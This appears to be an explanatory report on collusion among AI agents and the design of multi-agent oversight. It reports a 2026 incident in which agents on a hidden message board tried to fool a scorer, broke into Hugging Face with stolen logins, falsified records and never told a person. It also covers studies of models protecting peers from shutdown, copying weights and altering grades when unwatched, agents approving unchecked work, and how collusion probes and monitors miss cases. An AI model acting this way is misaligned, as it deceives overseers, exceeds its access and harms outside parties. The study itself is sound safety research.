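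Yudkowsky conceded that some possible sets of superintelligent systems would betray each other, and that developers might get relatively weak systems not to cooperate. He doubted that present training methods could reliably produce superintelligent systems of the right kind. He also doubted that the weak systems could stop stronger ones, which is a separate objection. Drexler wanted something close to a theorem before anybody dismissed the approach, and Yudkowsky did not expect a formal proof. It is more useful for a company to know how often its own auditors report, which neither argument can settle.

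### Different goals and opposite goals

Some people hope that agents with different goals will naturally oppose one another. If several AI systems do not share human goals, they probably do not share each other's either, so people might be able to arrange for each to gain by betraying the others. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* describes this reasoning and then argues against it.

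The flaw is that two agents can want different things and still both gain from cooperating. They have no common interest only if every gain for one is an equal loss for the other. In such a constant-sum game, the two payoffs add up to the same total in every outcome. (In the special case called zero-sum, the total is zero.)

Suppose two agents, A and B, each want to control the same computers, and people will shut both down unless they cooperate. If they cooperate, they will toss a coin for control.

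| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gets the computers | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B gets the computers | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| People shut both down | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Cooperating gives each agent an even chance of success, worth 0.5, and being shut down gives it nothing. The total payoff therefore differs between the two outcomes, so the game is not constant-sum. A would be indifferent between them only if B's success were as bad for A as its own success was good. For example, if A valued its own success at 1, a shutdown at 0 and B's success at −1, cooperating would be worth 0 to A, the same as a shutdown. Few agents would be that averse to a rival's success unless somebody had designed them to be.

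In the discussion of Drexler's argument, one participant argued that agents with far-reaching plans for the world would still be in a zero-sum contest, because one of them would eventually overpower the rest. The participant added that any alliance would be temporary, and that an AI might just as well ally with people against another AI. If some of the systems were partly loyal to people, they might even form the stronger side. Others replied that even fierce rivals can gain from an agreement, because war destroys resources and could kill both agents. Yudkowsky endorsed some of these replies.

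Even a brief alliance can also do harm. Two agents may conceal a flaw today and compete for computing power tomorrow. Whether AIs choose human allies depends on some of them having goals that favour people, or on people having something to offer that the other agents can trust. A variety of goals in the group does not alone provide either.

Designers can make agents' goals nearly opposite for a limited task, which is useful when the agents cannot change the rules that assign their rewards. In the debate training by Kenton and colleagues, the solver's and critic's rewards always added up to 1, so within the game one could gain only at the other's expense. But both could gain by tampering with the scoring program so that each received 1. Yudkowsky thought that giving two AIs exactly opposite goals would require far more control over their goals than current training provides.

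### Two agents or a designed ensemble

davidad, who proposed one of the open agency designs, took a position between Drexler's and Yudkowsky's in a comment on his own post. He found it convincing that designers could make collusion very unlikely, but thought this would take careful design and large ensembles. In an unconstrained game between two players, he sided with Yudkowsky, expecting the chance of collusion to approach certainty as the players became more capable. He gave debate before a judge as an example.

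The reporting game partly supports this distinction. With two agents and a 5% chance that the other reports, silence is worth 20 × 0.95 − 10 = 9. With twenty agents and the same chance for each other agent, it is worth −2.5. But if the agents predict each other well enough to lower that chance to 0.1%, the group of twenty colludes too. A large ensemble therefore discourages collusion only if its members are likely enough to report.

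In davidad's design, many separate systems estimate the state of the world, so a few of them could not easily distort the overall picture. He also proposed using AI to speed up a mathematical search whose results are checked, so they do not depend on the AI being honest. A bad suggestion might slow the search, but it could not make a false result pass the check. Where a company can organise work this way, the agents that make suggestions can do little by colluding except waste time.

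### What training rewards

The dispute so far takes the agents' goals as given. Christiano (2015), in *On heterogeneous objectives*, asked instead whether ordinary training would produce agents that collude. He began with an example that makes collusion look hard to avoid, in which two agents each have a daily chance to steal a cookie. A successful theft earns the thief 1. If the other agent interferes, the thief loses 2 and the other earns 1. At first it seems that nobody will ever steal a cookie, since each agent earns more by stopping a theft than by allowing it.

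However, each agent could commit to stopping the other's theft only if the other would stop its own, and both would then steal freely. If the designer makes commitments impossible, agents that interact repeatedly can get the same result by punishing interference later. If they meet only once, they may be able to collude by communicating or reading each other's reasoning. Even if they can do neither, they may know enough about how the other thinks to collude, or one may be able to simulate the other. Each fix leaves another possible route to collusion, and Christiano did not claim to have found them all.

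Still, he was not convinced that collusion was inevitable. Stochastic gradient descent, the most common way of training neural networks, puts the model in a situation, calculates which small changes to the model would have improved its score there, and makes them. If an agent ignored a theft when interfering would have earned it 1, this training makes it more likely to interfere next time. The changes don't take into account any better situations that its restraint might bring about later.

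A proof shows that, under certain mathematical conditions, the model will score nearly as well on average over many rounds as any fixed alternative would have scored in the same situations. An agent that regularly spared its accomplice would fall short of this, because an alternative that interfered would have scored higher.

The conditions exclude much of what people now want from agents. Neural networks do not satisfy the mathematical assumption of convexity. The proof also does not cover models that pursue long-term goals of their own, which training might produce. Christiano limited the argument to agents trained on their immediate actions, and agreed that nobody should expect more than a compromise from combining agents with conflicting long-term goals. An agent rewarded only at the end of a month-long project is closer to the case he excluded.

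Christiano listed several measures that might help. Developers can divide decisions into small pieces, each made by an agent whose only objective is its next reward, which leaves each agent little scope for complex plans. They can influence how agents reason about each other's choices. They can also find situations in which the agents would collude and train them not to, using other AI systems to help create convincing examples. Given these options, Christiano thought designs with conflicting objectives were still worth pursuing, but he remained worried about collusion.

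### When the agents are copies

In the reporting game, the agents decided independently. Twenty instances of one model may not, because whatever leads one to stay silent is likely to affect the others too. Suppose each still reports 5% of the time, but a common cause sometimes makes all twenty choose alike, and the rest of the time they decide independently.

| Share of occasions with a common cause | Chance that at least one agent reports | Value of silence |
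|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64% | −2.5 |
| 25% | 49% | 0.7 |
| 50% | 35% | 3.8 |
| 90% | 11% | 8.8 |
| 100% | 5% | 10 |

If the agents have a common cause on more than about 28% of occasions, they do better by staying silent than by reporting. The second column also matters to a company whose agents don't make this calculation, because twenty agents that always act alike expose no more violations than one would, as with a shared blind spot.

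In the last column, an agent treats its own silence as evidence that its copies will also stay silent. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent should reason this way, but the answer makes little difference here. An agent that always acted like its copies but did not use its own choice as evidence would still expect all the others to stay silent 95% of the time. It would value silence at 9, far more than the reward for reporting.

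One of Drexler's readers thought collusion between copies was reasonably likely and knew of no way to train a model to treat its copy as a stranger. Drexler replied that a designer should sometimes count all the copies of a model as a single source of information. Copies can still find it hard to coordinate if they cannot exchange new information or use a shared clock to time their actions. A designer can also save an agent's state and rerun it from there with different inputs, to see whether it behaves differently when it thinks an accomplice is present. A company also need not use copies in roles that should be opposed, such as designer and tester.

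Using a different model for the auditor should make its choices less dependent on those of the agents it audits. The size of this effect is hard to predict, because the studies of correlated errors measured wrong answers, not decisions to report another agent. A company would have to test this by giving each candidate auditor the same staged violations and recording which ones it reports.

### Three reasons for silence

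When agents say nothing about each other's violations, as about 1,200 of them did in July 2026, we cannot determine the cause from their silence alone. They may be cooperating strategically, each keeping quiet because it expects to gain. They may have a trained habit of helping other agents. Or they may be indifferent, seeing the violation but not thinking it their job to tell anyone.

The reviewing agent that notices the old reset link might fail to report it for three different reasons. A strategic reviewer approves the code because it wants the release to succeed and expects the tester to stay silent too. A habitually helpful reviewer approves it because the writing agent asked it to, and would do the same for an agent it would encounter only once. An indifferent reviewer was checking only whether the page displays correctly on phones, so it reports only that the page does.

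A company can look for the cause by staging violations and changing one thing at a time. The table shows the results we would expect from each cause.

| Cause | A report by another agent becomes more likely | The other agent stops asking for help | A person asks directly about violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic cooperation | More reporting | Little change | May lie if it expects the lie to work |
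| Habit of helping | Little change | More reporting | Mixed, since it also wants to help the person |
| Indifference | Little change | Little change | Answers truthfully |

These signs are rough. A strategic agent that suspects a test may behave well until it ends, and an agent can have several reasons for staying silent.

The remedy for strategic cooperation is to change what the agent can expect. Drexler's conditions, dependable auditors and a promise to investigate every report are all meant to do this. Punishing collusion in training may help, but it could also teach an agent to collude where nobody will notice. A company that relies on such training should therefore keep some auditors that run on a different model and had no part in the training.

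Rewards and penalties would do little in the short run to change an agent that helps other agents out of habit, because it is not weighing them. Since models tend to treat another agent's request as legitimate, developers need to add training examples in which the right response is to refuse the request and tell a person. The company can also state whose instructions the agent should follow, and have ordinary software reject requests from anyone else.

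Indifference is the easiest to correct. The company can explicitly make reporting part of every agent's task, provide a simple way to do it, and allow time for it. The reviewer's form could include a question about whether the reviewer noticed anything a person should know, even outside the change under review, and the system could reject any approval that leaves the answer blank. This may produce many trivial reports at first. It also helps with diagnosis, because an agent that saw the old link and knowingly answers "no" is no longer merely indifferent.

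## Have AI agents colluded in practice, and can it be detected?

AI agents have colluded, both in experiments and in a large unplanned incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and hundreds of them attacked another company together without any of them alerting a person.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed these events during six days at OpenAI. Two of them work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist at the safety group Redwood Research.

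### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified security flaw and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. An estimated 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw, so many of the agents had an impossible task and had not been told.

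Agents in this position often looked for ways to cheat. On the evening of 8 July, one of them began leaving messages on an internal system that all the agents could reach. More than 50 others joined within a few hours. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent each other over 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 95% of the agents were instances of a research model that OpenAI calls its "highly-persistent internal model", and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

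The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, and could have got full marks by submitting it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that a scorer would read the record of each run and disqualify agents that had not used the specified flaw. Hundreds of agents then spent days trying to fool a check that OpenAI was not using. They discussed the problem constantly without correcting the mistake, as we would expect from copies of one model that had all read the same document.

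The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, grew out of this effort. The agents were looking for information there about how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one agent found working login details for Hugging Face and posted them on the board. The next day, agents gained access to the company's servers, and hundreds stopped work on other projects to help. About 700 took part in all. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped running at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended them, and on 13 July Hugging Face locked out those that remained.

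### How the agents policed each other

More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined it. Wijk and colleagues describe one that refused entirely because it considered the attack malicious. Others may have done the same, since up to about 50 of the 533 stayed out and we don't know why most of them did. Another agent kept using stolen login details but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines because it thought doing so posed too great an ethical risk.

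In one case, an agent did stop another. The first agent had gained access to an email account and was considering writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It first asked the board for consent or a veto. A second agent vetoed the email as an attempt to manipulate a stranger, and the first one dropped the idea. The agent that cast the veto had the same name as the one that had found the Hugging Face login details and had not objected to breaking into a company.

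The agents also developed rules for working together. They could name an owner for a shared file, put a hold on changes to it, or veto another agent's plan. When one shared file disappeared and its owner stopped answering, a teammate that had a copy announced a countdown for vetoes and replaced the file only when none came. The rules worked less well when another agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan, heard nothing and went ahead. After a case of mistaken identity, at least 19 agents began publishing cryptographic keys so that they could sign important messages.

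On the message board, named owners, waiting periods, vetoes and proof of identity mostly helped a group of agents cheat more efficiently. People design very similar controls for groups of agents. An agent with a veto provides oversight only if it objects to what its operators would object to.

### Why none of them told a person

Most agents that joined the attack were pursuing their own tasks. The investigators had an AI system classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators did not check the classifications in detail.

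| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared computers or login details | 66 |
| To explore an opportunity | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset the program they were supposed to break into | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

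Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

A search of all the transcripts, which record each agent's reasoning and actions, found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human or reporting the activity in some other way, but none tried to. Some thought reporting was not their job. Others saw no easy way to do it and did not look for one. A few raised their concerns on the message board instead, treating it as the proper authority.

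This looks more like indifference and a habit of helping than strategic silence. Strategic silence requires an agent to consider reporting and decide against it, and almost none of these agents considered reporting. They often reasoned about getting past automated checks, but very rarely about hiding from people.

Agents sometimes volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn from the results. One agent hesitated to give up its large remaining budget but agreed after others urged it to. It believed that its own chance of success was already close to zero, so its choice was not purely generous.

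The result is less certain than the number of silent agents makes it seem, because the agents were mostly copies of one model and were reading each other's messages. If 1,200 agents had each had an independent 0.25% chance of reporting, there would have been a 95% chance of at least one report. Without that independence, their silence is closer to one observation of one model in one situation than to 1,200 separate observations.

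### What the incident leaves open

OpenAI had not asked these agents to oversee each other or given them a way to report violations. A reviewer told to report violations and given a way to do so might have behaved differently. The impossible tasks also gave many agents a shared reason to cheat. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have treated requests on the board as legitimate instructions. Examining this was outside the scope of the investigation.

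The incident also provides little evidence of how common such behaviour is. Most of the transcripts came from a search for agents that had used the board, a small fraction of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched. The investigators could not run the research model to see what it would do under other conditions.

The investigators also relied heavily on AI for the analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents on the board, did most of the reading of about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. It made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents in the transcripts. The investigators found no case of it lying, but said they might not have recognised one. The low count of agents that considered reporting depends partly on this model's searches.

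OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators said that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they marked. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that their wish to keep companies willing to invite outside investigators had influenced some decisions about the text.

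### Other message boards

OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unapproved message boards during training since May, so the July board was not the first. On 4 July, heavy traffic from agents caused an outage, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI then switched to a fresh copy of the affected system, which erased the messages. Within a day of the first new runs, agents with no access to the old board were communicating again. In September 2026, Von Arx and colleagues reported another case in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*.

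Defense One's *AI agents conspired to hack into networks and steal data* (2026) reports that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic also worked together to deceive people, share hacking tools and steal data in tests the UK's AI Security Institute described in August 2026. Both companies confirmed the results. The researchers had given the agents difficult missions, internet access and permission to disregard some security features, so the tests show more about what agents can do under pressure than about what they do in ordinary work.

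### Bengio's explanation from training

Two months after the July incident, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suggested in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that such behaviour follows from how developers train models. A model first learns to imitate a vast amount of human writing, and in doing so learns patterns that serve the writers' goals. Developers then train the model by trial and error, rewarding it for solving problems, completing tasks with tools, and behaving in ways that human raters approve of.

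A model trained this way acts as if it were still seeking rewards after training ends. Bengio argues that we should expect such agents to communicate and cooperate when their goals overlap, because doing so helps each of them succeed. He presents these ideas as hypotheses. If they are right, this behaviour could become more serious as models improve, because more capable models are better at finding actions that serve their goals.

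The incident fits this account fairly well. Nearly all the agents on the board wanted a way past the scorer, and an agent that shared a discovery could expect useful ones in return. Reward-seeking explains the sacrifices less easily, because an agent that ruins its own run does not benefit from what the others learn. Agents that thought they had already failed had little to lose, but the sacrifices may also have come from training on cooperative tasks or from imitating people who help each other.

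*Social Sanction Gaming gives Multi-Agent AIs Powerful Control over their Reinforcement* (Khoriaty and Riché, 2026) raises the further worry that agents able to communicate during training could help peers whose behaviour they prefer and hinder the rest. The agents that received help would succeed more often and earn more reward, so training would strengthen the behaviour their helpers preferred. An agent could do this without losing much reward of its own, so training would do little to discourage it. The paper describes the idea as speculative.

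### Models that protect other models

Experiments can make one agent responsible for another, which the July incident did not. *Peer-preservation* is a model's tendency to protect another model from being shut down, even when this goes against its instructions. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports tests of eight models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, GLM 4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1.

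*I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes one scenario in which a fictional company called OpenBrain told Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server, which would have shut down another AI. The prompts didn't ask models to protect each other. The models learned about the other AI, and their past dealings with it, from documents they read during the task.

All eight models sometimes protected another model by putting deliberate errors in their answers, disabling shutdown processes, pretending to comply, or copying the other model's weights elsewhere. They did this more often when the other model had been cooperative, and the highest rate was 99%. But they also protected peers they recognised as uncooperative, so returning favours cannot be the whole explanation. The presence of a peer also made models more likely to resist their own shutdown.

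In one version of the experiment, which is close to AI review, a model had to grade a peer's work. According to Fortune (2026), some graders appeared to mark accurately when they thought people were watching, then took steps to change the scores when they thought nobody was. A company that openly inspects a few gradings could therefore be misled about the rest.

The researchers did not settle why this happens. In another Fortune (2026) article, they suggested that models may be reproducing human patterns of protecting others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. They also mentioned "something resembling AI solidarity". These causes would call for different remedies. If the main cause is an aversion to harm, a reviewer might judge more honestly when it does not know a bad grade could lead to a shutdown.

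*From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) proposes hiding models' identities from each other. It applies this to TRUST, a system in which several models analyse political debates while another supervises them, by removing model names from everything the supervisor reads. But names are only part of the problem, since the agents on the July board knew each other by invented names and had no earlier relationship, yet still went to great lengths to help.

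### Approving work that nobody could check

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) also reports a test closer to everyday review than shutting down another model. In this test, which used a setup from earlier work by Shi and colleagues, two Qwen3 agents had to accept or reject each other's work over ten rounds. A bug in the setup kept each agent's messages too short to include enough work for the other to check.

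A careful reviewer would have rejected the work or said it could not tell. By the researchers' measure, at least one agent colluded in 229 of 480 rounds (48%). The agents had not been told to collude, and in only two of those 229 rounds did they mention coordination when explaining their decisions.

Rose and colleagues could not tell whether the agents were deliberately favouring each other or judging badly. A company that relied on the approvals would have the same problem either way. The test covered one model in one artificial situation, so the 48% rate may not apply elsewhere, but it shows how easily two agents can end up approving each other's work without agreeing to.

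### Prices that rise without an agreement

Economists have studied a similar problem among agents that set prices. Suppose two shops sell the same item, which costs each of them $6, and 100 customers a day buy from the cheaper shop. If both shops charge $10, they split the customers and each earns $200 a day. A shop that cuts its price to $9 earns $300 that day. If its rival matches the cut the next day, each then earns $150 a day. By the fourth day, the shop that cut its price has earned less in total than if it had kept charging $10. Two pricing agents that learn this from experience may keep prices high without communicating.

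Rose and colleagues cite three studies of collusion among AI agents. Calvano and colleagues (2020) showed that agents trained by trial and error can arrive at prices above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues (2024) found the same with pricing agents based on language models, even though nobody had told them to collude. Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) found that prohibitions alone did not stop collusion when agents were under pressure to get good results, so telling agents not to collude may not be enough to prevent it.

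These studies matter for oversight because agents can coordinate by watching each other's actions. Two agents that regularly review each other's code, and can see how their own work was graded, are in much the same position as the two shops. Each can learn that a strict review brings a strict one in return. Blocking messages between them would not prevent this, but the one-off, unobserved decisions that Drexler recommended would make it harder.

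### Agents in a virtual town

The startup Emergence AI has run longer simulations with less specific goals. Malwarebytes' *Researchers left AI agents alone in a virtual town* (2026) describes the startup's study, published in May 2026, in which ten agents lived in a virtual town for two weeks with instructions not to commit crimes. Most committed crimes anyway. Towns populated by Grok 4.1 Fast did worst and collapsed into widespread violence. The trade publication Verdict reports that every model had the same rules, so the differences came from the models and how they interacted.

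A town that mixed agents running on different models recorded 352 crimes, an intermediate result, and the count levelled off after seven agents had died. According to Newswav's *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds*, the researchers concluded that mixing models could partly reduce the extreme outcomes seen with every model except Claude. They also described "normative drift", in which an agent's behaviour depends on the agents around it as well as its own training.

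A count of crimes does not measure collusion, since an agent can steal without help. The simulations are more useful as a warning that testing each model separately may miss how the models behave together. A company should therefore also test the whole group over a realistic length of time.

Emergence AI later studied cooperation more directly, running eight simulations of how leading models handle cybersecurity threats. *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows* (Angelo, 2026) reports that the agents could easily team up to get around safety restrictions.

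### Looking for collusion inside the models

The simplest way to detect collusion is to read what agents write to each other. Rose and colleagues tested an alternative that uses a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. A simple classifier called a probe looks for a pattern in these numbers, such as one that is common when an agent is colluding and rare when it is honest.

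To train their probes, Rose and colleagues used 50 scenarios in which four agents form a committee and vote between two options. They ran each scenario twice. In one run, two of the agents first met in a private channel and were told to steer the vote towards the worse option without revealing their plan. In the other, all four were honest. Each probe learned which direction in the activations best separated colluding agents from honest ones, and scored each agent by how far its activations pointed that way. As a control, the researchers trained another probe to separate two random groups of honest agents, and it did little better than guessing, as expected.

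A single agent's score can be misleading, so the researchers combined all the agents' scores in several ways. One method takes the average of the two highest scores and subtracts the average of the two lowest. If the four scores are 2.1, 1.8, 0.2 and −0.1, the result is 1.95 − 0.05 = 1.9, which suggests that two agents differ from the rest. Scores of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1 give only 0.3. Another method measures how similar the agents' activations are, without using the scores, because sending or reading a hidden signal can change how an agent processes a conversation that all the agents see.

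The researchers then applied the probes to situations they had not been trained on. In one, four agents played blackjack. One of them counted cards and hid signals in ordinary table talk to tell a partner when to bet more. The two invented a new code for each game. In six other kinds of task, agents sabotaged a code review, for example, or manipulated a stock price.

The table gives the best results. Its last column shows the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen case of collusion higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

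| Test | Size | Had researchers told the agents to collude? | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee votes on new subjects | 100 runs | Yes | 1.00 |
| Blackjack with hidden signals | 40 runs | Yes | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Six other kinds of task | 72 runs | Yes | Well above 0.5 |
| Two agents reviewing each other's work | 480 rounds | No | 0.73 |

The first three rows cover four families of open-weight models: Llama, GPT-OSS, Qwen and DeepSeek. The results are impressive for probes trained only on committee votes, but the best method varied by model and task. A company would have to choose a method before knowing what kind of collusion to expect, so its results would probably be somewhat worse than the best ones in the table.

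The last row matters most for mutual review, but it has the weakest results, with three of the five methods doing no better than guessing. The probes learned from agents instructed to collude, so they may have partly detected the effect of those instructions, which would be absent in agents that start approving each other's work without being told to.

### The cost of false alarms

A company can't investigate every conversation that looks slightly unusual, so it needs a threshold that raises few false alarms. On the six other kinds of task, the best method caught only 38% of collusion when the threshold was set to flag 1% of honest runs.

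Suppose agents hold 10,000 conversations and collude in 100 of them. At that threshold, the probe would catch 38 of the 100, miss the other 62, and flag about 99 honest conversations. Nearly three quarters of its alarms would be false.

The probe did much better on blackjack, where one method caught every colluding game at the same threshold, but it was tested on only 20 honest games. A probe that raised no false alarms in 20 honest games could still have an actual false-alarm rate as high as 14%.

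Combining evidence from repeated conversations can help detect collusion. In the example above, a colluding group sets off the alarm 38 times as often as an honest one (38% against 1%), and stays below the threshold about 0.63 times as often (62% against 99%). A monitor can start with a value of 1 for each group of agents, multiply it by 38 after each alarm and by 0.63 after each quiet conversation, and call for an investigation when it reaches 100. Reaching 100 takes at least two alarms, and two are enough even with five quiet conversations among them. If the conversations are independent and the rates are accurate, an honest group has at most a 1% chance of reaching 100, however long the monitoring lasts. Rose and colleagues describe methods of this kind but leave large-scale tests to future work.

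Agents may also try to avoid detection. Das and colleagues told colluding agents that somebody was monitoring them. The probes still ranked colluding groups above honest ones fairly well, but at a fixed threshold they sometimes caught far fewer colluding groups.

### Reading messages or reading activations

Reading agents' messages is a poor way to detect collusion when the agents hide their meaning. Carissa Cullen, one of the study's first authors, says in Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* that Claude Sonnet 5 flagged every blackjack game as suspicious, including the honest ones. After seeing examples from the committee votes, a Claude Sonnet model caught 11 of the 20 colluding games. To do well, it needed examples of the kind of secret code the players were using, which a real monitor would seldom have.

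The July agents, by contrast, wrote to each other in abbreviated but readable English and openly discussed cheating in their reasoning. Anyone who had read the board could have seen what they were doing. When agents make no effort to hide, reading their messages is better than using a probe, because it shows what they are planning, while a probe produces only a number.

Detecting collusion from transcripts depends on accurate records and a trustworthy reader. In about 7% of the July transcripts, agents had successfully falsified the record of their own actions. All the cases the investigators found were small tests, but a company should keep its records where agents cannot alter them. Finding a trustworthy reader is harder, because only AI can read so much text in time. An AI monitor can come to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it watches, as GPT-5.6 Sol did with the agents it was studying.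 A probe cannot be persuaded in this way because it only applies a formula to a model's activations.

But a probe requires access to those activations. Developers have it for their own models, as does anyone running an open-weight model, for whom probes take fairly little computing power. A company that rents a closed model over the internet normally sees only the text, and in a group with several owners, probably nobody has access to every agent's activations.

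The two agents that approved each other's unchecked work would probably have escaped both kinds of monitoring, because they rarely mentioned coordination and the probes did poorly. The researchers could identify the bad approvals because they knew the work was impossible to check. A company that already plants known faults could also occasionally send a reviewer a file with an essential part missing. Any approval of that file would be a mistake, whatever the reason.

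## Is a population of AI systems safer than one dominant system?

Supporters of a world with many AI systems expect the systems to keep each other in check, while opponents expect that one system will eventually do something the others can't stop. A company can test its code reviewers by planting faults and seeing whether they catch them. Nobody can run such a test on all the world's AI systems, because they belong to rival companies, governments and private individuals.

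### The case for many rivals

Naam prefers many systems mainly for political reasons. In *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, he argues that concentrating too much power in one person, government or group caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century. He thinks the fear of a runaway AI rests on thought experiments with many unproven assumptions, so he puts the burden of proof on people who want a single system. He accepts that a world with many systems will have accidents and malicious use, as happened with the printing press and the internet.

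Naam argues partly from his family history. He was born in Egypt under a dictatorship and moved to the United States at age three. His father learned how much the Egyptian government had lied only when he could read uncensored books in America. Naam observes that people from such places often fear concentrated power more than dispersed power. His interviewers at the publication Superalignment call a single dominant AI an "uncorrectable monopoly" because no rival would be left to expose its mistakes or offer an alternative.

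Naam also doubts that a monopoly would arise naturally. Naam, who worked at Microsoft for thirteen years, says customers find it hard to leave an operating system because their other software depends on it, whereas switching language models can cost almost nothing. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, argues that a system that improves itself probably can't do it fast enough to leave its rivals behind, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, hardware takes time to build, and the leading developers are closely matched. If one system did start to pull ahead, the others could form a coalition against it.

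The science fiction writer David Brin made a related proposal in *Wired* in 2023. He thinks most experts picture AI as a corporate slave, a blob that spreads everywhere or a single machine ruler, and that all three lead to disaster. He would rather give the most powerful AIs separate identities, so that people can hold each one accountable. In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, Brin (2023) argues that the top AIs need incentives to become distinct individuals, since copies under one owner can't be rivals. He would also reward them, with memory or processor time for example, for exposing each other's faults. Finally, he would allow an AI that grows while behaving well to reproduce by splitting into smaller ones, which would keep any of them from outgrowing the competition. Brin admits this last part could be tricky.

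### The case for one system

Every additional developer of very powerful AI adds another chance for something to go badly wrong. A single developer would also have no competitor to beat, so it could delay a release for as long as testing took. And if the first such system were safe, its owners could use it to stop anyone from building a dangerous one.

Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of building a system that would cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it, and that these chances are independent. The risk is 5% with one developer, but with several it depends on how often the other systems can contain the one that fails, which is the main point of disagreement.

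| Chance that the others contain a dangerous system | Risk with 5 developers | Risk with 10 developers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23% | 40% |
| 50% | 12% | 22% |
| 90% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| 99% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

With ten developers, the others have to contain about nine in ten failures for the world to be as safe as it would be with one developer. But this leaves out the danger Naam cares about most, which is that the owners of a single system would misuse it. If there is also a 20% chance of disastrous misuse, the risk with one developer rises to 24%, and ten developers do slightly better even if they contain only half the failures. Racing could push the 5% up when there are several developers, so the comparison depends on guessed probabilities.

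Naam seems to accept the logic of the top row. When asked what would change his mind, he said he would have to believe that an AI model could by itself pose a material risk of extinction. In that case, other AIs presumably could not contain a failure.

The case for a single system has its own weakness, since somebody must get the design right without a rival to catch the errors. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records an August 2026 debate in which Yudkowsky said he expected current human institutions to be unable to align superintelligence (make it reliably do what people want). Irving strongly disagreed. If Yudkowsky is right, 5% is far too low for anyone, and his doubts about groups of AIs don't support building a single one now.

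### Where the comparison with human institutions holds

Brin says that reciprocal competition, though imperfect, has worked better than any other method in markets, democracy, science, courts and sports. Imagining the Digital Future's *The future is not determined by AI's capabilities* makes the same case, citing lawyers, businesses and scientists as rivals who hold each other accountable.

All of these contests have a referee. Opposing lawyers keep each other honest partly because the case is decided by a judge neither can dismiss, and because the police will enforce the ruling. When a reader told Brin that competing AIs would need laws, rules and referees, he agreed and said that people use politics to establish them. Another reader asked who would set the standards and oversee the bodies that enforced them. Human societies have the same problem, but they can usually replace a bad referee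 without overpowering it.

The parties are also roughly equal. A large firm may be far richer than any one customer, but it can't ignore the combined power of its customers, its competitors and the courts. Millidge's coalition would work the same way, provided no AI gets too far ahead before the others notice.

Punishment is harder to transfer from human institutions to AI agents. A person in prison can't keep acting through a copy, and a firm that ruins its reputation loses years of investment. An AI agent can return under a new name within seconds unless something ties it to a lasting identity. Brin's first condition addresses this problem, and meeting it would probably require a register of agents and their owners.

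Competition between AIs will protect people only as long as people control what the AIs are competing for. Under Brin's scheme, people would have to keep control of the memory and processors. Firms compete for money and politicians for votes, which customers and citizens can withhold. Rival empires, by contrast, checked each other for centuries without protecting the people they colonised.

One of Naam's readers objected more bluntly that diversity isn't automatically good, and gave the example of a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The comparison with institutions is most convincing where separate owners run systems of similar strength, an accuser can show people evidence they can check, and a court or regulator can penalise the offender. Rival laboratories that test each other's models come close to meeting these conditions, but they aren't met when two AIs accuse each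 other of subtle sabotage in a chip design that no person understands.

### When the group becomes the powerful system

A world with many AI systems might produce a dominant system without anybody building one. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call this possibility "patchwork AGI" in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They define AGI as a system that can perform any task people routinely perform, and they think it may first appear as a network of agents, none of which is an AGI by itself.

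One account starts from the uneven abilities of current agents, which have different tools, training and surrounding software. For example, a group can divide up the work and produce a financial report that no member could have written alone. Shared communication protocols let agents find and use each other's skills, and agents have a financial incentive to do so because a specialist is often cheaper than a frontier model.

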